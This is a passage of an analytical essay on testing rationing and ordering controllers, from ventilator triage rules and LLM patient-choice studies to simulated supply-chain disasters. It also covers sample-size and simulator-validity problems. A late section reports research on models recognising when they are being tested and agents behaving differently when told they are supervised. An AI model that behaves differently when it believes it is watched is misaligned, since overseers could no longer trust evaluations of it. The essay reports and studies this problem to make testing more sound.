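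Results from one hospital system may not hold in another. Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, used records of 3,707 admissions around Rochester, New York, to simulate a shortage with one ventilator for every two patients. Ranking by SOFA score alone slightly favoured Black patients over white patients (51.8% against 49.7%). In Li and colleagues' data, a SOFA rule put Black patients more than five points behind white patients.

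A deeper objection is that a score requires agreement on what counts as a good result. In the Rochester simulation, ranking patients by age saved the most lives and the most years of life. It produced 29 more survivors per thousand patients than a lottery, while New York's guideline produced 13 more. But the rules that saved more lives also spread the benefit less equally between racial groups. The law may also prohibit some rules regardless of their scores. In 2022, federal guidance on discrimination led several American states to revise their protocols, after disability advocates had objected to the use of existing illnesses as a criterion.

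Priorities can also legitimately change during a crisis. Doctors normally treat the sickest first, while crisis guidelines turn to those most likely to survive. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, give this shift a mathematical form. In their simplest version, the value of an allocation is

average chance of survival ÷ (1 + average chance − lowest chance).

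Suppose five weaker patients each have a 20% chance of survival, five stronger ones each have a 40% chance, and a ventilator doubles either. If five ventilators go to the weaker patients, everybody has a 40% chance and the value is 0.40. If they go to the stronger patients, the average is 50% but the lowest chance is 20%, and the value is 0.50 ÷ 1.30 = 0.38. The weaker patients therefore get them. With only four ventilators, the allocation reverses, because at least one weaker patient stays at 20% whatever the hospital does. Only the average then matters, so all four go to the stronger patients.

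Echenique and colleagues present such a tipping point as an accurate reflection of crisis guidelines, while a tester using a fixed parity ratio would count it as a failure. I don't think a simulator can show which view is right, and a single score such as Li and colleagues' reward hides the choice in a number like 1,000. Even without agreement on ethics, testers can use a simulator to check whether a rule achieves its stated aim, and to report survival and access for each group at each level of supply.

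### Language models choosing between patients

A hospital could take a shortcut and ask a language model to make the ethical judgement. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) gave a GPT-5 chat model 30,618 choices between two patients for services such as home monitoring or a fast specialist appointment. The instructions said that both patients had the same need, outlook and expected benefit. The patients differed only in details such as race, job and donations to the hospital, which should not have affected the choice.

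Compared with an even chance, being Black instead of white raised a patient's probability of being selected by the model by 16 percentage points, and being Indigenous raised it by 31. A high-status job lowered it by almost 20 points, and a record of large donations lowered it by 18. Nobody had asked for these preferences, though some people may approve of them as a correction for privilege. The model also chose the first patient listed 77% of the time, which has no ethical defence.

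The order in which options were presented mattered in hospital planning too. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, had Qwen3.5 models play a patient, a doctor and an operations manager, and choose between ways of running an emergency department. The options traded waiting time against the opening hours of a minor injuries unit. The waiting times and hours helped predict the choice better than presentation order alone in only two of six combinations of model and role. In a separate exercise on clinic appointments, discussion between the agents could erase the differences between their roles, so a hospital that wanted several viewpoints could end up with one. Simply averaging the agents' ratings preserved those differences.

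*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that all 11 models tested put justice above other principles of medical ethics. They usually interpreted justice as equal shares, and less often as priority for those in greater need. Ventilators can't be divided into equal shares, so the nearest equivalent is a lottery, which in the ten-patient example would lead to about one more death when there are six machines. A hospital might reasonably accept that, but it should make the decision itself rather than leave it to a model.

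Neither the GPT-5 study nor the emergency-department study involved rationing ventilators in a surge. But both suggest a simple first test for any model that might ration them, which is presenting the same two patients in both orders, changing a detail that should not matter, and counting how often the answer changes.

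## How the tests themselves can mislead

If Gandhi and Balas had always listed the same kind of patient first, they would have misread a preference for the top of the list as a preference between people. Stress tests of ordering systems can mislead in similar ways. Some of the best-documented examples come from MANGO Arena, the simulated supply chain in which a fire stops the last supplier's production for three periods. Amar tested the scripted policies described earlier and three small language models in this scenario, and published the measurement problems along with the results.

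### Three models and a fire

Each of the four companies starts with 24 units and $2,500, and cannot borrow. Customers want about 12 units a period, and an order normally takes three periods to arrive. The program blocks any order that exceeds a truckload, the company's cash or the production capacity, and records the attempt. Each model played six games, three with the fire and three without, and made 288 decisions in all. The table gives the average bullwhip ratios at the two ends of the chain.

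| Controller | Retailer, no fire | Retailer, fire | Supplier, no fire | Supplier, fire | Orders for zero units (no fire, fire) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the incoming order | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 0%, 6% |
| Order-up-to | 5.8 | 7.1 | 40.9 | 119.8 | 17%, 17% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 24.7 | 130.4 | 178.9 | 47%, 39% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 8.0 | 52.4 | 110.1 | 15%, 19% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 85.4 | 60%, 52% |

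Every model met at least 94% of customer demand in every game, so customers would hardly have noticed the swings. These came largely from ordering in bursts. In one typical game, the Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. The total, 126, is about what a shop with 24 units in stock needs to order to sell 144, but the orders were far more erratic than the demand. The game has no fixed charge per order, so the retailer gained nothing by ordering in bulk.

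The program blocked few orders for breaking the rules. It blocked one each from DeepSeek and Luna and seven from GLM, nearly all because the company could not pay. Amar searched the public message board by keyword and found no agent proposing a secret payment, but could have missed a subtler offer.

### Missing replies recorded as orders

In the first round of games, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls and eight of Luna's produced no usable answer. DeepSeek had reached its reply length limit, and Luna had exceeded its limit of 20 requests a minute. Each time, the simulator entered an order for zero units and logged a rule violation. This made the models appear to order erratically and break rules in periods when they had not made a decision.

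A single missing reply can badly distort the results of a short game. Suppose a company orders 12 units every period, but one call fails, so it orders nothing in that period and 24 units in the next to catch up. The variance of its orders is (12² + 12²) ÷ 12 = 24. If demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 9 to 15, its variance is 4, so the bullwhip ratio is 6. That is about the same as the ratio for the order-up-to retailer in the table, even though the company would have ordered the same amount every period if the call had not failed.

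Amar then allowed longer replies, slowed the requests and ran both models again. In the second round, Luna had one failed call and DeepSeek had seven, all because DeepSeek used its entire allowance on hidden reasoning and produced no answer. The table uses the second round for these two models, so DeepSeek's ratios probably still include seven zero orders that resulted from failed calls.

Amar now reports failed calls separately, which is better than deleting them. If a hospital's agent doesn't answer on Monday morning, no gloves arrive on Thursday, whatever the cause. The hospital needs to know how well the agent orders when it answers and how often it fails to answer. These problems also need different remedies, because a simple fallback such as repeating yesterday's order may cover a missing reply but will not correct a bad decision.

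### The same seeds, different results

Luna's games with the fire had no failed calls in either round. The prompts, settings and customer demand were identical, so only the randomness of the model's replies could make the results differ.

| Demand seed | Factory, first round | Factory, second round | Supplier, first round | Supplier, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.6 | 132.6 | 8.0 | 134.2 |
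| 2 | 6.9 | 113.4 | 6.6 | 94.2 |
| 3 | 83.1 | 52.2 | 94.2 | 28.0 |
| Average | 59.5 | 99.4 | 36.2 | 85.4 |

With the first seed, the supplier's ratio was 17 times higher in the second round. The retailer's average rose only from 10.5 to 12.1, so most of the divergence arose further up the chain, much as it did with the agent bullwhip in the Beer Game.

The rerun also reversed the conclusion about the fire. In the first round, the factory's ratio was 63.6 without the fire and 59.5 with it. In the second, the fire seemed to raise the ratio almost sixfold, from 17.1 to 99.4. Failed calls may have inflated the 63.6 figure, but they cannot explain the gap between 59.5 and 99.4.

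Error bars would have given some warning. The second-round difference of 82 is more than three times its standard error of about 24, but three games give only a rough estimate of the variation. A 95% interval therefore has to extend about 4.2 standard errors each way, from roughly −20 to 185, which includes zero.

Two findings held in both rounds. DeepSeek and Luna amplified demand more than a company that just repeats its incoming orders would, and at every company DeepSeek also amplified it more than the order-up-to policy did. Amar ran GLM only once, so nobody knows how stable its results are.

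Some of the noise is avoidable. The fire starts in period 5, so games with and without it should be identical for the first four periods. In MANGO Arena, they can diverge as early as the first reply. Reusing recorded answers until the prompts differ, as Joo and colleagues did for their typhoon warnings, would remove these differences. It wouldn't remove the randomness after the fire, so the tester would still need many more than three games.

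### How many runs a test needs

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. Long and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini's costs in the 25-week Beer Game had a standard deviation of 45% of the mean. The standard error of the average cost is therefore 26% of the mean with three runs (45% ÷ √3) and 8% with 30 runs.

Rare failures need a different calculation. If a controller fails in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

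*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large.

| Runs | Standard error of average cost | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 63% |
| 10 | 14% | 26% |
| 30 | 8% | 10% |
| 100 | 4.5% | 3% |
| 300 | 2.6% | 1% |

A hospital that sees no failures in 30 simulated epidemics can't rule out that its controller fails in one epidemic out of 11. Comparing two controllers can take even more runs. If the standard deviation of each controller's cost is 45% of its mean, a tester needs about 80 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in cost, and about 320 runs of each to detect a 10% difference.

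Cost is a weak reason for running so few tests of small models. Amar's pilot cost less than $1 for 18 games, so 300 games at the same rate would cost less than $17. Larger models cost more, and some failures are much rarer than 1%, so detecting them would take more runs. Running one fire scenario 300 times also tests only that scenario, and the repetition reduces error from chance but not from a badly chosen scenario or an unrealistic simulator.

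### What a simulator leaves out

Testers have to choose between breadth and detail. Ivanov and Dolgui note that tests of a whole supply network usually represent only its structure, without stock or ordering rules. Such a test may leave out the controller. Testers who add those rules can often model only fragments of the network, so they may leave out the distant supplier whose closure would do the most damage.

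Many simulators also omit how people respond when supplies fail, such as by switching materials, paying more, finding another seller or using less. Germany provided a large-scale example in 2022, when Russia cut off gas that had covered more than half of German consumption. That March, before the cut-off, a group of economists estimated that a sudden stop would reduce German output by 1–3% in the first year. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6–12%. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) compares these forecasts with the outcome, in which the economy shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated.

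Much of the disagreement concerned how easily firms could replace gas, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of zero, every product needs a fixed amount of gas, so a 20% cut in gas means a 20% cut in output. At 0.05, which is still very low, the loss is only 2.7%. The standard formula gives this result if gas makes up about 1% of costs:

output = (0.01 × 0.8⁻¹⁹ + 0.99)^(−1/19) = 0.973,

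where 0.8 is the remaining share of gas and 19 comes from (1 − 0.05) ÷ 0.05. A simulator that rounds the elasticity down to zero therefore overstates the loss about sevenfold.

In practice, German industry cut its gas use by 26% and households by 17%, and Germany bought more gas from other countries. Chemical and glass makers reduced production by up to a fifth, but this did not set off the expected chain reaction through the rest of industry. Moll and colleagues argue that fear of a collapse had led the government to keep buying Russian gas and to take a softer line on sanctions. A stress test that is too severe is therefore not necessarily the cautious choice.

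Moll and Schularick were defending a forecast they had helped to make, and nobody can observe how the economy would have grown with Russian gas. A national economy also has more ways to adapt than a hospital ward. A ward cannot find a substitute for a ventilator overnight, and in a pandemic every other hospital wants the same substitutes. A sensible tester would run the scenario with and without substitution and report both results.

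A test that leaves out adaptation can understate losses as well as overstate them, so adding a safety margin will not correct it. In *Adaptive rerouting reshapes impacts of maritime chokepoint disruptions*, Devetak, Verschuur and Klimek (2026) simulated 35,954 ships that change course when a canal or strait closes. They compared the resulting losses with those from a simpler calculation that keeps every ship on its usual route. The simpler calculation greatly overstated the global loss from closing the Strait of Malacca, where ships can take a short detour. It understated the loss from closing Suez or Panama, because a long detour also makes a ship late at its later ports.

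### Checks against real disruptions

Devetak and colleagues also tested their model on the grounding of the container ship *Ever Given*, which blocked the Suez Canal for about six days in March 2021. They compared arrivals at each port in the 20 days before and after the blockage. The simulated changes had a correlation of 0.65 with the real ones, so they account for about 42% (0.65²) of the variation between ports.

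This is encouraging, but it is a weaker check than the German one. The researchers built the model after the blockage, using shipping records that include 2021. Correlation doesn't measure scale, so a model that predicted changes twice as large at every port would still have scored 0.65. The simulation also assumed that captains knew when the canal would reopen, but the real captains learned this late. In a separate simulation that closed Suez, Panama and Malacca for 50 days, knowing the reopening date reduced the loss from 4.62 days of normal traffic to 3.78.

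Neither case involved an AI controller. The Beer Game, typhoon and gym-invmgmt studies compare controllers with one another, with formulas or with people, but none checks its results against a disruption that happened later. ShortageSim comes closer by comparing its simulations with real medicine shortages, although its agents knew how long each shortage had lasted.

A company could check its simulator's predictions fairly cheaply. Before any disruption, it would save the controller, the simulator and the predicted loss for each scenario. After the next port closure, it would run the saved simulator with the actual dates and demand and compare the result with its stock records. If the prediction is still wrong, either the simulator has an error or it leaves out something people did. Without the saved copy, engineers will be tempted to adjust the model until it fits the known event.

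### Agents that recognise the test

In their sample prompt, Long and colleagues tell the model that it is the retailer "in the Beer Distribution Game". A model trained on text about the game may have learned that demand is about to double and that players tend to forget the orders already in their supply line. Joo and colleagues left the name out, but a model may still recognise the game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes an experiment that disguised simple, well-known games by rewording the rules and moves. Models often recognised the games when the disguise was mild, but much less often when it was stronger.

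Rewording the game had little effect on how the models played, which suggests that they were not just repeating memorized moves. Testers should still change the delays, costs and demand as well as the names, because a memorized solution to the standard game would then no longer fit.

Models can also often tell tests in general from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of both kinds. Shown one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each commercial family did best.

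A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same when they say they are being tested. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested.

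For ordering agents, open announcements of monitoring are probably a bigger concern than subtle clues. Every company's prompt in MANGO Arena includes a notice that the organiser enforces and records the rules. Amar acknowledges that the low number of violations therefore reflects how agents behave when told they are supervised. Amar plans to compare agents with and without this notice, and to leave some rules unenforced.

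### Tuned controllers and student opponents

Trying many versions of a controller and reporting the best one makes it look better than it is. Suppose ten versions are equally good and their costs vary by 45% between runs. With 30 runs of each, the one with the lowest measured cost will on average appear about 13% cheaper than it is, and with only three runs of each, about 40% cheaper.

Long and colleagues list 23 combinations of model and aids for the 20-week game. The best, which combined a spending limit with shared customer demand, cost $652. The same model cost $678 to $728 with one or neither of these aids. If these costs vary as much as Qwen-3 4B's did, each average has a standard error of about 5%, so some of these versions could easily rank differently in a rerun. The gap between them and the average student team is far too large for this variation to explain.

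The usual protection is to choose the controller's settings on one set of runs and measure its performance on another. Joo and colleagues did this for their order-up-to policy, setting its targets on 400 demand sequences that they did not use in the test. Once developers can download all 22 scenarios in the gym-invmgmt benchmark, they can train on them, so a buyer should keep a few scenarios private. The Beer Game's spending limit was also fitted to the test, since it came from the game's own total demand.

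The choice of human opponents also matters. Long and colleagues defend their use of students by citing earlier research in which students and managers performed similarly in the Beer Game. But the 25-week comparison still rests on only six student teams, after the exclusion of a seventh that spent almost $80,000. The six listed costs average $6,239, although the paper prints $6,739, and their median is about $3,530. GPT-5 mini's cost of $3,927 was 37% below the average but 11% above the median.

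Amar also plans to use student teams, who will play with the same rules and disaster cards as the models. That will make the comparison fairer, but a company deciding whether to install an agent needs to compare it with its current system, including the planners who know the products and can call the supplier.

### Finding a weakness without predicting an event

Defenders of stress testing can reply that many of these objections rest on a misunderstanding of its purpose. Ivanov and Dolgui classify a pandemic as a case of deep uncertainty, in which nobody knows beforehand what will happen, when, or with what consequences, and they use simulation to search for bottlenecks. A test that reveals a dangerous dependence on one factory is useful even if that factory never burns down.

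The reply works best when engineers can confirm the weakness outside the simulator. For example, anyone can test the learned policy that kept buying after the Ecuadorian earthquake by giving the network a stock level above its usual range and seeing whether it still places a large order. This doesn't require knowing when the next earthquake will come. Similarly, a log of unanswered calls is direct evidence that an agent sometimes fails to respond.

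A stress test is much less informative when a controller passes than when it fails. Passing is evidence only against failures that the simulator can produce and that are frequent enough to appear in the number of runs performed. A test with fixed lead times cannot show how an agent behaves when deliveries slow down, and an attacker built from the same language model as the defender, as in ReflectiChain, may overlook the same weaknesses.

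The reply also fails when a decision depends on the size of the loss. Everybody in the German debate already knew that reliance on Russian gas was a weakness. The government needed to know whether losing the gas would reduce output by 3% or 12%, and a model that only identified the weakness could not provide that estimate.
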